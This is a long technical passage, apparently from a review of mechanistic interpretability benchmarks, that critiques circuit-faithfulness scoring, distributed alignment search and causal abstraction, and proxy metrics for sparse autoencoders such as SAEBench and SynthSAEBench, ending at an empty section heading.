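Researchers knew before MIB that these choices affect faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the name circuit that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. The original researchers had replaced whole components with averages at particular word positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations at every word position.

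The score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that the second method gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

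Their most interesting case is the compiled network that computes the fraction of "x" symbols. One of its connections carries only the position of each symbol, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activation on that connection with its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the network, so by that test it is. An earlier comparison used the circuit found by zeroing as ground truth, but tested three methods that swap in activations from other inputs or approximate doing so. None of them fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the ground truth to the methods and applied all three to connections, all three recovered it perfectly. The ground-truth circuit therefore depends on the intervention, even when the network's program is known.

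Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many circuits can pass the same behavioural test. They gave five language models a simple copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They ran ACDC three times per model on each of five sets of words, which differed in how common the words were, and got 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were consistently larger. However, connections found only for one set of words also helped on the others, and repeated runs on the same set produced different circuits too, so the size difference doesn't show that models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

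The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny XOR network therefore also occurs in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that did use different components, and their tests detected the difference.

They also found that a loose test can make a poor circuit look accurate. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, not just those the method selected. Keeping them all raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

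Comparisons between circuits can be just as fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in a normal network with the ten most important in a network that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order in both networks. The overlap between the two sets (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) was then 0.67, which suggests that the networks use much the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, even though the circuits and their scores hadn't changed.

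### Ranking circuits of equal size

If faithfulness depends on the replacement, it may sometimes score the worse of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models and on ten InterpBench networks. They ran four methods 30 times on each task and made every circuit the same size as the published or planted one, so that size couldn't explain any difference. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method.

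The faithfulness score uses KL divergence to measure how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. Separately, the circuit that gave the same answer as the full model more often on 100 fresh prompts was judged better. (One task counted correct answers instead.) Both measurements replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts (resampling). A pair of circuits counts as *misranked* if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the fresh prompts.

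| Method | Pretrained models: pairs misranked | Average loss | InterpBench: pairs misranked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% | 0.3 points |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% | 0.1 points |

The loss for a misranked pair is the difference in answer agreement between its two circuits, in percentage points. Most losses are small. Each fresh prompt was tested with three sets of replacement activations, giving 300 answers per circuit, so a loss of one or two points is a difference of three to six answers. Because faithfulness was measured on a different 100 prompts, chance alone would misrank some pairs this close.

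It can't account for everything. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by randomly swapping parts of the published ones. Among these circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in pretrained models had a loss of at least five points.

The test for which circuit is better deserves as much scrutiny as the score it is used to judge. Answer agreement under resampling is another behavioural score, and a fairly coarse one. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 48% and 52%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first is far closer to the model by KL divergence (0.01 against 0.69), but only the second gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues would count this against faithfulness, but the second circuit isn't obviously the better explanation. They accept that the two measures can disagree in this way, and say the question is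 how often this happens and how much it matters.

The standard was made with resampling, so it also favours faithfulness scores that use resampling. For pretrained models, the share of misranked pairs was 18.0% when the score used resampling, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Some of that increase must come from the mismatch between the replacement used for the score and the one used for the standard. If the standard had used zeros, scores that use resampling might have misranked more pairs.

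Geng and colleagues also used answer agreement to decide which circuit was better on the InterpBench networks, even though each has a known, planted circuit that they could have treated as the better one in any comparison. On nine of the ten networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. On the tenth, both agreed 100% of the time. Under this rule, a faithfulness score is wrong if it ranks the planted circuit above an EAP-IG circuit that agreed with the model more often.

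To run the planted circuits in the same way as the others, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection of each component, which expanded one circuit from 30 connections to 587. A competing circuit of that size might contain most of the connections that matter. Even so, if answer agreement usually ranks other circuits above the planted one, we can't use it to identify the true circuit. Geng and colleagues concede that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being the mechanism, and that they have shown only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour. Their standard does detect damage, since agreement generally fell as they replaced more of a reference circuit.

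They attribute the misranking to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which then compute under conditions that never normally occur. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's own activations on randomly selected outside connections, trying up to 50 selections until the ranking reversed, and then checked the result on the fresh prompts. The reversal held in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals enter the circuit was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

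This is good evidence that rankings depend on what the excluded connections carry, but weaker evidence that the restored ranking is the right one, because the search tried many restorations specifically to find ones that would bring faithfulness into line with answer agreement. Geng and colleagues also point out that restored activations may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way of scoring circuits.

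### Faithfulness as a necessary condition

Supporters of behavioural scoring can accept most of this and still argue that a correct circuit ought to reproduce what the model does. A circuit that doesn't must then be wrong or incomplete, even if many wrong circuits pass. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses faithfulness in roughly this way, to supplement comparisons with circuits found by hand, which are also imperfect. It also tests whether a good score could be due to chance. For the name task, a circuit with 0.4% of the model's components was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those had up to about 60% of the components.

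That is a sensible use of the score, but it supports rejecting bad circuits more than ranking methods on a leaderboard. On GPT-2, five of the methods in the first MIB table have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. All five pass any reasonable threshold, and the differences between them don't indicate which circuit is correct.

A true circuit also has to meet this condition only when the replacement is suitable. The circuit may rely on a constant from outside it, such as the positions in the compiled network. Replacing outside activations with values from another prompt usually preserves such constants, while replacing them with zeros removes them. Anyone who tested the planted circuit in InterpBench's bracket-counting network with zeros would probably have rejected it, even though it had passed every swap its designers used to certify it.

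## Internal variables matched to an assumed algorithm: the MIB variable track

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what they compute. MIB's second track tests claims about that computation. Researchers write down an algorithm the model might follow, then search the model's activations for the algorithm's intermediate values, such as the carry in an addition. Nobody knows whether the model follows the algorithm, so the labels again depend on how the model behaves when researchers swap part of its internals.

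### Swapping the carry

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with schoolbook addition. For 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, the last digit is still 2, but the tens digit drops to 3 and the answer becomes 32. If some part of a language model's activations holds the carry, copying that part from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32. Copying everything would give 77, so an answer of 32 distinguishes copying the carry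 from copying the whole problem.

As with the AND network, the score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention training raises this score by changing the network. MIB keeps the network fixed and compares methods by how well they choose which part of the activations to swap.

A swap that did nothing would score an IIA of about 25% on MIB's addition task, so zero is not the natural baseline. Half of the task's pairs are random, and in about half of those the swap shouldn't change the answer. In the non-random pairs, it always should. In the test on facts about cities, where swapping Paris's continent shouldn't change its language, a swap that did nothing would score about 50%.

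### Five ways to choose what to swap

A network may spread a variable over many coordinates of an activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) therefore learns a set of directions to swap. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates the two activations, swaps the coordinates that stand for the variable, and rotates back. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the two inputs and the columns of P are the learned directions (perpendicular, with length 1), the patched activation is

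h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Training adjusts P until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. For the carry, P has 16 directions.

Three other methods start from ready-made features and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. One uses the raw coordinates, another uses the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the third uses the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions that researchers hope are meaningful. The fifth method swaps the whole activation and requires no training.

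The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| Method | Carry, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | Position of the right option, Gemma 2 | Letter of the right option, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) |
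| Mask on principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) |

DAS had the best average in 19 of the 20 combinations of task, model and variable. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma 2, where Mueller and colleagues consider all the results to be at chance, so the ranking of methods there means little. Two of the combinations, both on the name task, use squared error instead of IIA.

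When methods are compared by their best layer, DAS was behind in five of the 18 combinations scored by IIA. Four of those five concern the letter of the correct option, where the best layer is a poor way to compare methods. The activation at the end of the network determines the next word, so copying all of it necessarily copies the answer. This is how the crudest method, copying the whole activation, reached 100%.

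SAE features had a lower average score than raw coordinates in all 16 combinations where both were tested, though their best-layer score was one point higher in three. Incomplete swaps may have lowered the SAE scores. An SAE reproduces an activation imperfectly, and Mueller and colleagues left the part it missed at its value from the base input. Any of the variable held in that part would not have been swapped.

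### Training on the score

DAS minimises the cross-entropy between the algorithm's predicted answer and the network's output after the swap, and IIA measures how often that answer is the network's most probable output. Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS scores highest, and treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without seeing the algorithm.

The masks train on the same objective, however, so the shared objective can't by itself explain why DAS beats them. DAS also has more freedom, because it can choose any directions, while a mask can only keep or drop the features it is given. Any 16 raw coordinates are among the sets of directions DAS could have chosen for the carry, so it should at least match any mask of that size on the training data, unless its search gets stuck in a local optimum.

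MIB scores all methods on examples they didn't train on. This penalises methods that memorise their training pairs, but it doesn't remove the advantage of training on the score. For example, DAS might find a direction that turns 42 into 32 by a route the network never uses, and that direction may work just as well on new sums. Another method might find where the network really stores the carry but still rank below DAS on new sums, because a later layer recomputes the carry from the digits.

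DAS is good at finding directions that control the output in the way the algorithm predicts. This advantage becomes a bias when people treat the score as evidence that the network itself uses those directions.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that intervening on a direction can change the output as intended even if the network does not use that direction. Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first is *disconnected*, meaning it differs between the two inputs but does not affect later layers. The second is *dormant*, meaning it affects later layers but is the same for both inputs. Let the base activation be (−1, 0), the source activation be (1, 0), and the output equal the second coordinate.

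Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Suppose we instead swap only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along it, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output rises to 1. A difference in the disconnected coordinate has switched on the dormant one. Swapping only along the other diagonal gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so the two effects cancel when we swap the whole activation.

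Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in GPT-2's name task, inside an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the published figures and reports that swapping along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer raised it by 8%.

The illusion needs a disconnected direction that varies with the feature and a dormant one that can change the output. Makelov and colleagues expect both in the MLP layers between two components that pass a feature along, because many directions have no effect on the output of an MLP's last step. They consider the *residual stream*, the running total that all layers read from and add to, less prone to the illusion. They used DAS to find a direction there that encodes the position of a name, and confirmed its role with further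 experiments on the mechanism. MIB's tests mostly use the residual stream, so the original result doesn't show that MIB's scores are illusory.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give more reason for concern. They trained single DAS directions on 90 tasks and up to 14 models, and compared each direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. At 4,630 places in six small models, swapping the whole activation had no clear effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but DAS produced a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Just before the output, where swapping the whole activation is equivalent to swapping the input, one DAS direction for a film review had about three times the effect of the whole-activation swap. The training objective accounts for much of this kind of excess. When they changed only the objective, to target the true effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones, the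 learned directions had effects close to the true one.

Their comparison doesn't apply directly to MIB. In their tasks, the model should give the source input's answer after a swap, so there is no obvious reason for swapping part of a representation to work better than swapping all of it. In MIB, swapping the carry should leave the digits unchanged, so swapping a well-chosen part should work better than swapping the whole. MIB therefore also has no simple ceiling for detecting when a learned direction does too much.

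Wu and other developers of DAS replied to the original paper. Méloux and colleagues summarise one of their arguments as saying that a direction found by DAS still lets its user predict and manipulate the model, which may be all that an explanation is for. But Mueller and colleagues have a stronger requirement, that features play the same mechanistic role as the algorithm's variables.

### One network, many algorithms

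A method could avoid the illusion and still match the wrong algorithm, since two algorithms fitted the XOR network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues repeated that search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. They matched the variables to plain sets of neurons, so the ambiguity didn't depend on an unusually flexible way of reading the activations.

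More flexibility makes it worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary reversible function, called an *alignment map*. They proved that some such map will then match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
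- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if an activation still identifies the input, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, the map can return whichever activation makes the later layers give the predicted answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

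The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used a simple algorithm for the name task, with a variable for the order in which the names appear. The maps reached 100% IIA on test examples even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. In a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, linear maps lost accuracy in the third layer of a small network, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there. Non-linear maps showed no such drop in that layer.

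This matters for MIB because its leaderboard accepts non-linear methods. In the BlackboxNLP contest, one team entered two such methods, both extensions of DAS. On Llama 3.1, both raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%. One was also tested on the carry, where it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods might find features that aren't in the model, and ask for more controls. The more flexible of the two uses its extra network only during training, so the risk may be smaller than in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) also trains a non-linear map through interchange interventions.

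Multiple explanations are not always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations at different levels of detail can both be right, since a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and counted conflicting explanations.

### Restricted maps, rival algorithms and new inputs

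Defenders of IIA can answer that researchers can restrict the map. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as a test of a stated hypothesis under a stated kind of intervention. The hypothesis consists of an algorithm and its alignment with the network. A high score supports that hypothesis to the extent that a wrong one would have scored lower.

Limiting the map to rotations makes a low score possible. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, since a score that measures the network rather than the map should behave this way, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored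 higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may do some of the task themselves. They will also miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly.

Testing rival algorithms helps when they make different predictions. MIB applies a similar test to two variables in its multiple-choice algorithm, which first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is D in the base question and the second option, labelled Q, in the source question. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q. A feature that passes one test fails the other, so a high score is evidence of which variable the feature holds. But both variables belong to the same assumed algorithm. A stronger test would also fit DAS to a different algorithm, with the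 same number of directions and the same training data, and compare the scores. This could rule out an algorithm that scores badly, though the XOR network shows that several might still score perfectly.

Testing on new inputs can show that a map has overfit its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map no longer matched the algorithm well. The private test in MIB's name task makes a similar check. This check is less useful for detecting the subspace illusion, because a dormant route can work for any name. Detecting the illusion requires evidence beyond the score, such as Makelov and colleagues' experiments on how the rest of the network reads and writes the direction.

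The most persuasive result in the variable track may be DAS's failure to find a carry variable in Gemma 2. DAS was trained to find directions that make the carry prediction come true, the same objective it was scored on, yet it scored 31%, where doing nothing would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. They searched only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so the carry could also be stored elsewhere.

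## Sparse autoencoders scored on proxies and synthetic features: SAEBench and SynthSAEBench

Mueller and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they searched Gemma 2 for a carry variable. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without such a hypothesis, using a huge number of unlabeled activations from a model, and hope that it will find the model's features.

For an activation x, the *encoder* computes a long list of numbers z, and the *decoder* rebuilds the activation from that list:

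z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the function f sets most of them to zero. A latent *fires* when it isn't zero, adding its direction (a column of W_dec) to the reconstruction x̂. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and an SAE for it might have 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 200 fire at once. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the number of firing latents small.

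This objective doesn't guarantee sensible features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for pigs and another for mammals. Both should fire on "pig", but the training objective favors fewer firings, so the SAE may end up with a latent for pigs and a latent for every mammal except pigs. With this change, called *feature absorption*, the reconstruction is just as good, but the second latent no longer represents a natural concept.

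Training doesn't produce a unique set of features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Nobody has such a list to check the latents against.

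### Where SAEBench gets its labels

SAEBench scores SAEs on eight proxies instead. Five of them show the range of labels it relies on.

*Sparse probing* uses the categories of existing datasets, such as biographies labelled by profession. To test for nurses, researchers find the latent whose average value differs most between nurses' biographies and the others, then train a classifier on that latent alone. Other versions use two or five latents. The labels give each person's profession correctly, but they don't show which features the model has. If the model has no single feature for nurses, an SAE that represents this faithfully will lose points.

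*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) takes its labels from how zeroing latents affects a trained probe. Suppose all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. A probe trained to tell the professions apart may rely on gender. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much the probe improves on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, and a probe trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is the 8-point gain divided by the original 20-point gap, or 0.4.

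*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) also measures damage to probes. Researchers train one probe per profession, then zero the latents that matter most for the nurse probe, for example. If that probe loses 12 points of accuracy and the others lose 2 on average, the score is the difference, 0.10.

In *automated interpretability* (autointerp), a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description, such as "words for kindness". A judge, which is a second model or another copy of the first, reads the description and predicts which of 14 new passages make the latent fire. The correct answers come from the SAE itself, so the judge's mistakes don't affect them. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent fires, but not that the language model being studied uses the latent. The scale is also misleading. A judge that always answered "no" would score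 about 71%, because 10 of the 14 passages are random ones on which the latent will rarely fire.

The labels in *RAVEL* come from changes in the model's output. Researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. They choose which latents to copy by training a mask on the same two goals that the score averages, so the score partly reflects how good this search is, as it did for DAS in MIB.

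Karvonen and colleagues ran the benchmark on more than 200 SAEs. One type, the *Matryoshka* SAE, is trained so that its first few thousand latents give a decent reconstruction without the rest. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but came first on five of the eight proxies, including sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. These scores are evidence of better features only to the extent that the proxies measure feature quality.

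### Controls with random parts

One way to test a benchmark is to score an SAE that shouldn't do well on it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took a standard SAE for Gemma 2 and made two damaged copies. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder so each latent got another latent's direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of firing latents about the same.

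| | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (5 latents) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(*sae-probes* is a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.) Shuffling made no difference to the first three proxies because they depend only on when latents fire, so an SAE could have every direction wrong and still get a perfect score on them. The random SAE did worse on all six. Its autointerp score of 0.744 might look respectable, but a judge would get about the same score by always answering "no".

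As a subtler control, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs normally but froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, sparse probing on a single latent gave 0.70, the same as for a fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, it gave 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got from a single raw coordinate of the model.

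Korznikov and colleagues say that their controls match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). That claim is too strong for the frozen SAEs, because on RAVEL a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and a frozen encoder 0.63, while full training gave about 0.73. The close matches on RAVEL and autointerp come from a third control, in which each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

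This limit still leaves a lot of room for learning. If a random direction r is at right angles to a true feature f, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third control can therefore learn a good deal about the model, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the proxies than the frozen decoder's result on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

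Another option is to keep the SAE intact and randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of them. In the largest model, the autointerp scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear difference. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation, the scores fell to near chance.

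Traces of the input words probably explain this result, as with the probe that found sentiment in an untrained network. Latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few words. A description like "fires on the word 'Tuesday'" is accurate, so its high score is correct, but it describes the text more than anything the model has learned. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the autointerp scores didn't reflect this difference.

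Comparing the features directly does distinguish the trained model from a randomised one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAE features from a randomised model had little similarity to those from the trained model, while two sets of SAEs trained separately on the same trained model were more alike.

### SynthSAEBench

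These controls can show that a proxy is too lenient, but not whether it ranks good SAEs correctly. For that, researchers need activations whose features they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate them without a language model. Each synthetic activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where d₁ to d₁₆₃₈₄ are known directions, cᵢ is the strength of feature i (usually zero), and b is a constant. About 34 features fire at a time, some far more often than others.

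The data imitate three complications that researchers expect in real models. First, the feature directions overlap, because 16,384 of them have to fit into 768 dimensions. Second, some features tend to fire together. Third, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of a parent's four children can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.

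Two scores measure recovery. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The *F1 score* measures how closely a latent's firing matches the presence of its feature. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations and its latent fires on 120, of which 90 contain the feature. Precision is 90/120, recall is 90/100, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.82.

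Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974, so the information was available. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs' reconstruction improved and their recovery got worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions that add up, and the formula for a makes this assumption true. They write that an SAE that fails even then has "little hope on real LLMs". Because the benchmark shares the SAEs' main assumption, it would be a poor way to compare them with methods that don't make it, but it is a reasonable way to catch SAEs that fail under favourable conditions.

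The small size of the recommended SAE makes the test harder, however. It has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, which makes it more likely to blend several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, because they think SAEs for real models are always too small as well. But if the synthetic features are more crowded or entangled than real ones, an SAE could fail here and still work on a language model.

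The ranking can depend on the simulation, as with IHDP. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs of the right size on simpler synthetic data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close variant, recovered 3 of the 3,200, though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7% to 9%. So Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench doesn't appear in these data.

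### The 2026 audit

Chanin, who had helped build both benchmarks, then used SynthSAEBench to audit SAEBench. The audit checked whether six of SAEBench's scores stay the same when an SAE is scored twice, whether they improve during training and separate different SAEs, and whether they track the known ground truth.

For the first test, Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, or 23% of the score. Two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself, for anyone to be confident that one was better. For sae-probes with five latents, the standard deviation was 0.2% of the score, and the necessary difference was 0.008.

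Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. For all four, TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell during training. SCR also fell at large settings, and for two of the SAEs it fell even at the usual setting of 10. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the scores are faulty. The result is suggestive, but a falling score could in principle be right, because training improves reconstruction, and the Matching Pursuit SAEs show that better reconstruction can go with worse features.

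The third test is therefore the important one. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and built synthetic versions of the proxies. For example, one probing task is to predict whether feature 1,347 is firing. The table shows the rank correlation between each proxy and MCC across the SAEs. The settings are the number of latents used for probing, or removed for TPP and SCR.

| Proxy (settings) | Small | Medium | Large |
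|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the largest setting, SCR tends to give better SAEs lower scores (−0.64). This may not carry over to real SAEs, because that setting removes 12% of a synthetic SAE's latents but under 1% of a 65,000-latent SAE's. The result at the usual setting of 10 is more damaging, because a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. Chanin built this perfect SAE by giving it the first 4,096 true directions and the exact strength of each feature. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to MCC, and it tracked MCC better (0.42) when the task involved features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn.

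Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR, and rates sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Its scores had very little noise, improved steadily with training and separated different kinds of SAE better than the other proxies did. But the synthetic test covered sparse probing in general, not sae-probes and its 113 datasets, and the shuffled decoder shows that sae-probes can't detect wrong directions. It was also poor at separating SAEs of the same type. When Chanin compared four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 scores differed between them by clearly more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

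### Descriptions that pass one at a time

SynthSAEBench can't test autointerp or RAVEL, because it has no text for autointerp to describe and no language model whose answers RAVEL could change. RAVEL scores did at least collapse when Chanin shuffled the decoder. For autointerp, the main alternative is to have people look at the features.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for doing this. Three experts used it on an SAE with 16,384 latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Three language models had described each latent, and each description had three automatic scores. One expert compared two latents with similar directions. The first seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", and the second fired only on "state". Each description was accurate, so scoring the latents separately did not reveal this fault,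 which the expert saw only by comparing them. It resembles the pigs and mammals example.

Kim and colleagues also compared the experts with a rule that used only the automatic measures. The rule classified 58% of the latents with no coherent pattern as "well explained" and identified only 10% of them correctly, compared with 67% to 87% in the experts' sessions. The rule did better on latents that split a concept arbitrarily, catching 77% compared with the experts' 23% to 44%, but here it used the similarity between two latents' directions, not a score for each latent. This suggests that comparing latents matters more for finding these splits than having a person look for them, though a rule this blunt may also flag many sound pairs.

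Overall, a single expert's session was barely more accurate than the rule (an F1 of 0.37 to 0.41, against 0.36). Each expert inspected only about a hundred latents closely enough to give a final label, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. One of the researchers settled the reference labels after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, and Kim and colleagues say that these labels are not independent ground truth.

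### Whether synthetic features can validate a proxy

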